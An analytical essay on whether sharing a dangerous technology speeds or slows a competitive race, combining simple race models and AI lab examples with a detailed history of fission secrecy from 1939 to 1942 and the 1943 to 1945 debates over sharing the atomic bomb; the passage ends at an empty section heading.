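# Does sharing a transformative technology speed up or slow down a race?

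## What can be shared, and the two ways sharing changes a race

In a technology race, several people, firms or states work towards the same breakthrough, and the first to reach it takes a prize, such as a market or a weapon that nobody else has. How hard and how carefully each competitor works depends on what the others are doing, or seem to be doing. If the technology is dangerous, one competitor's accident can hurt all the others. Nuclear physicists argued in 1939 about whether to share such a technology, and AI developers are arguing about the same question in 2026.

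In the typical case, the first inventor is ahead of a rival who would accept more risk or do more harm with the same technology. The inventor's lead can be measured in months or in capability. The inventor has to decide what to reveal. Secrecy protects the lead, but it may also frighten the rival into working harder. Sharing may give the rival less reason to hurry, though it gives up some of the lead. Both arguments are plausible, and people who make one often have a different kind of sharing in mind from people who make the other.

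### Five things a first inventor can share

The least that a first inventor can give away is the fact that the technology is possible. Bostrom (2011) pointed out in *Information Hazards* that a demonstration alone can make successful imitation more likely, because imitators no longer have to fear spending years on something that cannot work. This fact is also the hardest to keep secret, because using a technology tends to reveal it. For example, when an American company wanted to build a commercial plant to enrich uranium with lasers, one worry was that a profitable plant would inspire other states to develop the process themselves, even if the company kept the classified details secret for decades (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*).

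The next thing that can be shared is the method or the finished artefact, such as a blueprint, a recipe or a working machine. Some of these help the recipient much more than others. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) compares a research paper about an AI system with the system's code. Other researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone because so much depends on fine adjustments, whereas anyone with enough computing power could run the code for an advanced system.

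Safety knowledge covers how a technology fails and how to prevent those failures. Stafford and Trager (2022) note in *The IAEA Solution* that the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps states that have renounced nuclear weapons run their civilian nuclear plants more safely. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) thought openness about safety techniques was unambiguously good, so long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. That condition matters because explaining how to keep a reactor from overheating, for example, also involves explaining a fair amount about how reactors work.

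A first inventor can also reveal how far it has got without revealing how it got there. An AI company does this when it publishes its new model's test scores but keeps the model to itself. Such news may alarm a rival, but it can also sustain an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that would both be better off going slowly. When the risk is moderate, each firm keeps to the slow pace only if it would learn soon enough that the other had sped up.

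Finally, a company could share the benefits without sharing technical knowledge, for example by letting its competitors own some of its stock so that they profit if it wins. Bostrom's reason for doing this is that the more competitors expect to gain even if they lose the race, the less motive they have to put speed before safety.

### The diffusion effect and the incentive effect

Sharing changes a rival's behaviour in two ways. The diffusion effect is the change in the rival's speed from gaining knowledge it can use. The incentive effect is the change in how hard and how carefully the rival races because sharing has changed the prize, the rival's fear or the gap between the racers.

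The two effects of sharing can work in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival has 60 units of work left and does 2 units a month because it fears the first inventor will shut it out. It will finish in 30 months. Now suppose the first inventor shares a method that saves the rival a third of the work. At the same pace, the remaining 40 units take 20 months, so the rival finishes 10 months sooner. But if the gift, or a promise that came with it, removes the fear and the rival slows to 1 unit a month, it needs 40 months and finishes 10 months later than it would have without sharing.

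In symbols, a rival with work W left and pace e finishes after W/e months. If sharing removes a fraction s of the work and changes the pace to e′, the rival finishes after (1 − s)W/e′. Sharing delays the rival only if

e′/e < 1 − s.

If sharing saves a rival a third of the work, it delays the rival only if it also cuts the rival's pace by more than a third. A first inventor who shares the benefits but keeps the method private saves the rival almost no work (s is close to zero), so any drop in the rival's pace makes the rival finish later.

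The formula overstates the incentive effect because it treats speed as proportional to effort. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI development without that assumption. In its model, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research, from 50 to 25 percent, delays its arrival only from 18 months to 22.1, because its stock of computers keeps growing and research has diminishing returns. Giving a rival less reason to race would therefore delay a technology of this kind by less than the formula implies.

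The incentive effect can either oppose the diffusion effect or reinforce it. *Information Hazards* gives an example in which they oppose each other. An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) shows how they can reinforce each other. It models two firms that do not know whether the first stage of their project has a solution, and a firm that has failed for long enough quits. If its opponent discloses a solution shortly before that point, the firm may stay in the race, because it now has both the knowledge and a new reason to use it.

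Gan also gives the clearest case in which the incentive effect dominates. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake. If they race in secret, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from another group's scenario and does not offer them as estimates. If every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so working faster no longer helps win the prize. Each laboratory also bears all of the danger its research adds, instead of a third. They slow to the pace they would have chosen together, finishing in 69 months with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

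The result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the common stock grows by the average of the three laboratories' contributions. Three laboratories that pool their findings therefore advance no faster than one working alone, which sets the diffusion effect to zero. Gan also assumes that the laboratories are equally careful, so none has a less careful rival to worry about. He lists further limits: real publication comes with a lag, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what domestic ones publish. The model is good evidence that an incentive effect could be large, but it cannot be used to judge whether that effect outweighs diffusion.

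### How much a document carries

The size of the diffusion effect depends on how much of the necessary knowledge fits into a document. The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot pass on in writing. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked. Soviet engineers with stolen plans of the first atomic bomb still took four years to build the industry needed to make it, slightly longer than the original project.

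Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi go further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), arguing that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them.

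Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment that points the other way. The American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. But design is the part of the work that can be put on paper, and the experiment did not require the physicists to machine plutonium.

The tacit share of the knowledge also shrinks with time. Dennis writes that early users of PCR, a technique for copying DNA, needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, whereas laboratories now buy a machine. So a disclosure that helps a rival very little at first can help a great deal a decade later. Software that runs as soon as someone copies it is an extreme case, at least for people who only want to use it, but building the next version may still take skills that the copy does not contain.

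### How soon, who first, how carefully

People who say that sharing "makes the race worse" may mean that the technology arrives sooner, that the wrong party gets it first, or that whoever builds it takes less care. Sharing can improve one of these outcomes while worsening another.

In the earlier example, the rival has 60 units of work left. Suppose the first inventor is 24 months from finishing. Under secrecy, the inventor finishes 6 months ahead of the rival. Sharing removes a third of the rival's work. If the rival then finishes in 20 months, the technology arrives 4 months earlier, and the less careful party has it first. If sharing instead leads the rival to slow down, so that it needs 40 months despite having less work to do, the inventor has a 16-month lead. It can spend part of that lead on tests and still finish first. The technology then arrives later than under secrecy but is better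 tested. This assumes that the inventor uses its lead for caution, which it may not do.

Real projects do not have known finishing dates, so race models usually use a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that an event, such as a discovery or a disaster, happens given that it has not happened yet. For a constant monthly hazard h, the probability that the event happens within t months is 1 − e^(−ht). Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened.

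For discoveries, we can calculate separately how soon someone will succeed and who is likely to succeed first. Suppose the first inventor has a constant hazard of success of 6 percent a month, the rival has a constant hazard of 2 percent, and the two work independently. The expected wait for the first success is 1/(0.06 + 0.02), or 12.5 months, and the rival's chance of winning is 2/8, or 25 percent. If sharing the method doubles the rival's rate to 4 percent, the expected wait falls only slightly, to 10 months, while the rival's chance of winning rises to 40 percent. Sharing will therefore appeal to someone who wants the technology early and does not mind who has it, but not to someone who fears the rival.

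Even sharing safety knowledge can also bring a technology sooner while making it safer. Gan considers what happens if safety research becomes a quarter more productive. If laboratories kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing laboratories respond to the lower danger by moving more of their computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66 percent, and about a quarter of the safety gain is lost to the faster pace.

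Developing the technology later does not automatically make it safer either. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful system in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of each step to a stronger system. Delay helps if people learn something about safety in the extra months. Otherwise, slower development prolongs exposure without making the steps less dangerous.

### What a historical case has to show

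Models of this sort can show that an effect is possible, but we need to look at cases to learn which effect has actually been larger. A case counts as evidence only if we know what the rival did, what it knew when it did it, and what it would have done otherwise. The last is the hardest to determine. If a rival would have built a machine on the same date anyway, the fact that it received the design first shows very little.

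Pakistan's bomb is a good test of the diffusion effect. According to news reports that Dennis repeats with some caution, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a nuclear weapon in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis judges that the transfer did little to speed up the programme, since Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. That may well be right, but nobody observed how the programme would have gone without the blueprints, and the judgement rests more on a general view of tacit knowledge than on records of what the engineers could do before and after the transfer.

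After the United States decided in 1952 to found a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the older laboratory at Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. This is only rough evidence of how much documents leave out, because some of the failure came from the designers' ambition to build completely different weapons from those of Los Alamos, using novel materials and techniques.

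To assess the incentive effect, we have to consider what the rival wrongly believed as well as what it knew. The American bomb programme began as a race against Germany, which decided against a comparable project at about the same time. "Only one party was actually running", Dennis writes. A historian who looked only at what the two governments did would miss the fear that drove the American effort. If the Americans had received reliable news of the German decision, they would have learned how far their rival had got, but nothing about how to build a bomb. Whether they would then have slowed down is again the third question, and answering it requires knowing how much of the American effort depended on Germany.

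## 1939 to 1942: physicists try to keep fission research secret

Fear of a German bomb was influencing physicists by early 1939, before any government had a bomb programme. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. The news reached Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, in New York in January 1939. He had been looking for a way to release the energy in nuclei since 1933.

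Szilard had spent almost as long looking for a way to keep the idea secret. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he persuaded the British government to keep his patent on it secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the elements he then had in mind. They also found scientific secrecy alien.

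### Why neutrons per fission matter

It takes a neutron to split a uranium nucleus. If the split nucleus releases new neutrons, these can split further nuclei, and the reaction can sustain itself. Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and each of these has a probability p of causing another fission. One fission then leads to

k = νp

further fissions, and to kⁿ fissions after n steps. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, it grows. With k equal to 2, about 80 steps are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

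A chain reaction needs p, the fraction of neutrons that go on to split another nucleus, to be greater than 1/ν, where ν is the average number of neutrons released per fission. Since p cannot exceed 1, ν must be greater than 1. The higher ν is, the more neutrons a reactor can lose. If ν is 2, more than half of the neutrons must split another nucleus. If ν is 3.5, 29 percent is enough. The true value is about 2.5, which requires 40 percent. Physicists could not build anything from ν alone, but they could use it to judge whether a chain reaction in uranium was worth pursuing.

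### Szilard asks for silence

Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who had just left Fascist Italy. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, as Szilard later put it. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, whereas Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that there should be no publication if fission released neutrons. But in the letter itself, which survives in their correspondence, he wrote only that some physicists in New York had discussed withholding results, that they had reached no definite conclusion, and that he would cable if they did. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about other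 matters and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. When the French note arrived, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the most important fact, the number of neutrons.

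On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. In the meantime laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and a group in Washington that had also seen neutrons agreed to withhold future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review* was also part of the plan, but it still needed the agreement of the French.

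According to Weart, who relied on later recollections, Joliot's group refused for several reasons. They doubted anyone could build a bomb for many years, and they were right about the bombs people then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Joliot believed in open science. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia rather than from Fermi or Niels Bohr. If another group published first, the French might fail to raise the money to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of unpublished papers passing between four countries to reach Germany anyway.

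A news agency's mistake made agreement on secrecy harder. Science Service, which supplied American newspapers, reported that the Washington group had announced the discovery in February. That group had seen only the few neutrons that fission fragments give off some seconds later, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Joliot cabled that the plan was "very reasonable" but came too late. Szilard explained the error, but Joliot answered that he favored publishing now. On 19 April he wrote that he agreed with a pact in principle, but said it would have to cover every laboratory capable of working on the question.

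Columbia then released its own papers, and Szilard and Zinn's *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (1939) came out on 15 April. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, attributes the pact's collapse to Joliot's refusal. That is a fair account of April, but Szilard had made no definite request in February, when the French had published nothing about neutrons, and some of his own Columbia colleagues did not want the pact.

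### What the April paper set off

Joliot's group sent *Nature* a second paper on the day of his last cable, and it appeared on 22 April. The paper estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

Within days of the French paper, Georg Joos in Germany wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes Harteck's warning that the first country to use the new explosive would have "an unsurpassable advantage over others". On 29 April, a week after the paper, German scientists met under the ministry's auspices and set up what became the Uranium Club to coordinate fission research. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting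 with uranium. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about this time, though he is less sure of that.

The news also helped the Americans who wanted their own programme. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt (reproduced by the Nuclear Museum) that cited Joliot's work, along with Fermi's and Szilard's, as the reason to think a chain reaction was possible.

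This is the best-documented case of publication starting rival programmes. The French paper contained almost nothing an engineer could use, so it spread little technical knowledge. It mainly changed incentives, by persuading people that fission could yield something valuable and that others might get it first.

It is harder to say how much time Szilard's pact would have gained. Fission was a German discovery, and according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was common knowledge in 1939 that a very destructive bomb had come closer. In May, *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939), published in *Nature*, discussed the danger that a system undergoing such a reaction might explode. But the measurement needed ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, and Weart found only two groups attempting it that winter, in Paris and at Columbia.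 If both had kept quiet, a German laboratory would have had to do the experiment itself. That might have taken some months, and by September the war would have given governments a reason to look into uranium anyway.

### Silence as a game

Szilard's plan for secrecy could work only if every laboratory withheld its results, while a laboratory that published would get credit for the discovery whether or not the others published. Economists later modeled this kind of choice, but a simple hypothetical example is enough to show what went wrong in 1939.

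Suppose a laboratory values a kept secret at 3 units and sole credit for a discovery at 2. If it publishes and others do too, it shares the credit and gets 1. If it stays silent while another publishes, it gets nothing. Let q be the probability that all the other laboratories stay silent. Silence is then worth 3q on average, and publishing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Silence is better only if q is greater than one half.

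This makes large pacts fragile. If each of the other laboratories has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, then with five others q is 59 percent and staying silent is worthwhile. With ten others q is 35 percent, and even a laboratory that wants the secret kept will publish. Joliot was right that a pact had to include everyone who could break it, but each additional member made it less likely to hold.

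A laboratory that thinks a bomb unlikely will value the secret less. If it puts the value at 1 unit instead of 3, silence is worth q and publishing is worth 1 + q, so it should publish no matter what the others do. Fermi, Bohr and the French all doubted that a bomb was near. The argument was therefore partly about physics, and better promises would not have settled that disagreement.

Szilard and his friends tried to change the incentives. If the date a journal received a paper protected its author's priority, scientists would lose less credit by staying silent. In the example, if a laboratory is guaranteed half a unit of credit when it stays silent, silence becomes worthwhile once q exceeds a quarter. Eugene Wigner raised the same problem in a letter to the British physicist Paul Dirac, warning that American scientists might suffer if they alone withheld their papers. Szilard later proposed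 extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing before they had established a reputation.

He also thought Columbia could punish a laboratory that published by withholding its own results. If Columbia stayed silent after the French note, he argued, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because Columbia could read his results and he could not read Columbia's. This might have worked against a group that was well behind, but Joliot's group was level with Columbia and could make the next measurement itself.

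### The voluntary system of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing almost as before. Szilard had not given up on secrecy. In July he had written to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense". In April 1940 he asked Joliot to reconsider, citing reports that Germany was preventing publications on uranium and working on it in secret.

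In February 1940 Leo Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper calculating how a reactor might work, but asked the editor not to print it until further notice. He was more open about the paper's existence. Einstein warned in a second letter about uranium, reprinted in *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012), that the paper would be published unless somebody held it up. The warning was perhaps meant to prod a slow government into acting. The official uranium committee did very little. At its April meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

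The hardest result to keep secret was a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had just found that it absorbs very few, which suggested that a carbon reactor could work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the Columbia papers go ahead a year earlier, took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the result secret. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. This element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

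Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June carried a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This is the first step towards plutonium. Neither had broken a promise, because they had not seen that their work on new elements had anything to do with fission. Self-restraint depends on authors recognising which of their results are dangerous, and Turner's unpublished paper was the one most likely to have warned McMillan and Abelson.

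Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just started a better system. Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee allowed harmless papers to be published and circulated sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers. It promised to publish the sensitive papers later with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks this voluntary system covered all American fission research.

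Weisskopf had offered much the same promise about dates in 1939, but Breit added control at the journals. Authors could no longer decide on their own to publish first, and someone who knew the whole field now decided what was sensitive. The war had also given American physicists much less reason to fear that a colleague abroad would publish first, because British physicists had already stopped publishing on fission and France was collapsing. Physicists' estimate of the danger had changed too. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The same rules would probably not have held in the spring of 1939.

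The historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *Restricted Data*, which Science for the People reviewed, how the scientists' self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly" into government control over publication, and then over nearly all information about atomic research.

### Did the missing carbon figure mislead Germany?

Weart writes that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if Fermi had published the carbon measurement, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and gave it up.

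Carbon mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, here in millibarns. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had predicted about 3 millibarns for carbon. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a carbon reactor would not work if the figure reached 7.8.

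In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg built a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source in the middle and measured how the neutrons spread. The characteristic distance neutrons travelled before absorption was 36 centimetres, but Heisenberg's figures implied 61. To see whether impurities were responsible, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of the graphite and tested the ash. It absorbed about 7 percent of the neutrons passing through it, rather than the roughly 25 percent they would have expected if impurities explained the shorter distance. They therefore attributed the absorption to the carbon itself and put its absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1.

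They were wrong because the graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, and much of the boron escaped as vapour when they burned the graphite. After the war Heisenberg told an interviewer that Bothe's mistake had led the project away from graphite, and many popular histories repeat this. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this account, based on the original German reports. It follows the historian Mark Walker, who had already warned against trusting Heisenberg's account without checking it.

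The Germans suspected impurities in their graphite. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle pointed out that boron might explain Bothe's result and could have been lost when the graphite was burned. Within a year he had measured about seven boron atoms per million in the graphite. When the army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged in its report that the graphite contained some boron and that the true figure for carbon was probably lower. It still rejected graphite, on the ground that nobody could make it purer in practice.

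Park and colleagues think this was a reasonable judgement about German supplies. American physicists had the same trouble with vanishing boron, in experiments only two weeks before Bothe's, and overcame it mainly through luck with materials. In the winter of 1941–42 they learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania that a manufacturer could use to make graphite with much less boron. A test reactor with the new graphite reached a k of 0.995 in May 1942, just short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction. The largest American producer then worked under the highest wartime priority to supply a still purer grade, and Fermi's reactor ran that December. By Park and colleagues' corrected figures, the purest American grade contained the equivalent of 1.4 parts per million of boron, compared with 6.6 in the German graphite. German manufacturers had lost their imports of American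 petroleum coke in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

Heavy water also seemed to have its own advantages over carbon. Höcker had calculated that, for the same mass of uranium, carbon would multiply neutrons about a tenth as much as heavy water. A plant in Norway had already raised its output of heavy water from about 20 litres a year to a ton, and the army expected to expand it further.

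If the Germans had read Fermi's figure, they would have doubted Bothe sooner, but they would still have needed purer graphite. Fermi and Anderson had measured 3.0 millibarns, exactly what Heisenberg had predicted, though Park and colleagues think this result was partly due to errors in the experiment. Some evidence supports Weart. The former head of the Siemens graphite works told Heisenberg after the war that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. A published American result might have led somebody to ask. But Siemens would probably have purified the graphite by heating it, which removes most impurities but leaves the boron behind.

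Withholding the figure probably led the German project to trust Bothe's mistaken number for some months longer, but it is unlikely to have kept Germany from building a reactor. The army was losing interest by early 1942 anyway, because it wanted work that would produce results during the war. The silence also affected countries that were not enemies. Soviet scientists at first did not take carbon seriously either, and the British thought it an unlikely choice and followed the French refugees in favouring heavy water.

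### Flerov notices the silence

Before the war, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. A letter in *Physics Today*, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, reports that he looked through recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany and found no mention of fission. He concluded that scientists there were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

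Silence is informative only if a reader would otherwise have expected papers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Flerov began by thinking there was a 20 percent chance of a secret American programme. He would put the chance of silence in the journals at 90 percent if the programme existed and at only 10 percent if it did not, since fission had been the busiest subject in physics. Finding no papers, he should raise his estimate to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69 percent. If the subject had been fading anyway, so that silence was 60 percent likely without a programme, his estimate would have risen only to 27 percent. By that reasoning, censors should let through enough harmless papers to make a field look active but unexciting. Breit's committee did pass some papers, but by 1942 Flerov could find none.

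It is easy to give Flerov's letter too much credit. Soviet scientists had already used open publications to argue for a weapons programme. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) called for military work on uranium based on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. Stalin did not start a programme until late 1942 or early 1943, and it was small. Wilson Center's *Pervukhin Mikhail* attributes the decision both to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence about the Anglo-American project. Stalin could learn far more from that intelligence than from the absence of fission papers in journals. According to the website Scientific Russia, the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that the Western work existed.

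The letter was therefore one prompt among several, and probably a minor one. Even with the spies' reports, Stalin did not treat the bomb as urgent. In September 1944 Kurchatov, by then the programme's scientific director, was still pleading with the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support.

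## 1943 to 1952: whether to share the atomic bomb

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had done much to found atomic theory, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. When he reached England, the British government told him that the Americans and British were well on their way to an atomic bomb. He spent much of the next two years trying to persuade both governments to tell the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany, about the bomb before it was ready.

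### Bohr's open world

Bohr put his case to President Roosevelt in a memorandum of July 1944, which he later made public in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He expected the great powers to compete in secret after the war, each driven by fear of what the others were preparing. The only remedy he could see was an agreement under which all countries would publish their scientific discoveries and open their large plants, industrial and military, to international control. He thought this could work because making the explosive material took a very unusual kind of effort, which inspectors could recognise.

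In March 1945 he wrote that the first talks need only cover how each ally would act if possibilities that physicists everywhere already knew about became real, so they could begin without handing over the design. Timing mattered most to him, because an offer that would be friendly advice before the bomb existed would look like coercion afterwards. An early offer would also let the allies judge each other's sincerity by what each was prepared to give up.

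Churchill was visibly irritated when he heard this in May 1944. Roosevelt was more encouraging in August, but in September he and Churchill signed *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), in which they rejected the idea of informing the world and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Soviet agents had been reporting on the project since 1941, so Stalin would have learned little he could use from Bohr's first step, except that his allies were willing to tell him about the project.

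The later steps were harder because they required inspectors inside the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Secretary of State James Byrnes pointed out that American representatives could barely find out what was happening in Romania and Bulgaria. He asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, whether full inspection was possible in Russia, and Oppenheimer finally admitted that the situation was "pretty bad".

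Bohr never had a good answer to this. In 1948 he suggested that the United States offer complete mutual openness anyway, arguing that a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause. That embarrassment probably would not have kept Stalin's government from refusing.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, sent the Secretary of War *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), on how the world should first learn of the bomb. It proposed that the United States explode one in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. America could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it in war and was ready to give it up under supervision. According to the report, a surprise attack on a Japanese city would make that offer very hard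 to believe.

The demonstration would reveal only that the bomb worked. Governments would control the bomb by controlling uranium. International agents living at the mines could ration the ore so that no country had enough to make bombs. If governments trusted each other more, they could mine freely and account for every pound of uranium.

If no agreement was likely, the committee gave the opposite advice. The United States should not demonstrate the bomb at all, unless Congress would not pay for the work without a demonstration. Other countries would then join the race only reluctantly, "on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that a bomb could be built, while the United States spent five or six years building a real stockpile.

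The case for revealing the bomb therefore depended on the chance of a treaty. By the committee's reasoning, the worst course was to prove that the bomb worked and then fail to get an agreement, which is roughly what happened. The committee expected the race to begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration.

### Stimson's offer and the cabinet

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was late to support sharing. In July 1945 he wanted to go slowly with any disclosure to Russia until it put into effect the freedoms in its proposed constitution. By September he had decided that the Russians would resent such a demand and that it would make an agreement less likely.

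In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) proposed that the United States talk to the British and then approach Moscow directly. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without the others' consent. The three might also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy. France, China and the United Nations could join later, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a debate among many small countries.

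Stimson admitted that this might bring a Soviet bomb "a little sooner", but he thought it was riskier to negotiate with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would increase both Soviet distrust and the Soviet effort. The weak point in his argument is that he said little about how anyone would check that the Russians had stopped. He relied on the principle that trusting a man makes him trustworthy, which was optimistic in Stalin's case.

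The cabinet discussed the proposal on 21 September, and several members seem to have misunderstood it. According to the Truman Library's minutes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson asked whether America should give everything and receive nothing. He recalled how the country had scrapped warships after the previous war and then slept until Japan attacked. The Attorney General wanted to keep carrying a big stick. Truman reminded them that the question was only about scientific knowledge, and that nobody proposed to share the industrial methods. Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy and successor, later noted in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make the weapon itself.

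OSTI's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic, but the minutes show that more members agreed with Stimson than flatly opposed him, and that several others wanted to wait. James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, called the bomb "the property of the American people" and compared concessions to the Russians with the appeasement of Hitler. Opposition was much stronger outside the cabinet. In polls that month, about 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets.

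General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had a simpler argument for secrecy. In April 1945 he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and peace much more likely. Byrnes hoped to use the lead in bargaining at a conference of foreign ministers in London that September, but the Soviets made no concessions. Their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon.

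### How long the monopoly would last

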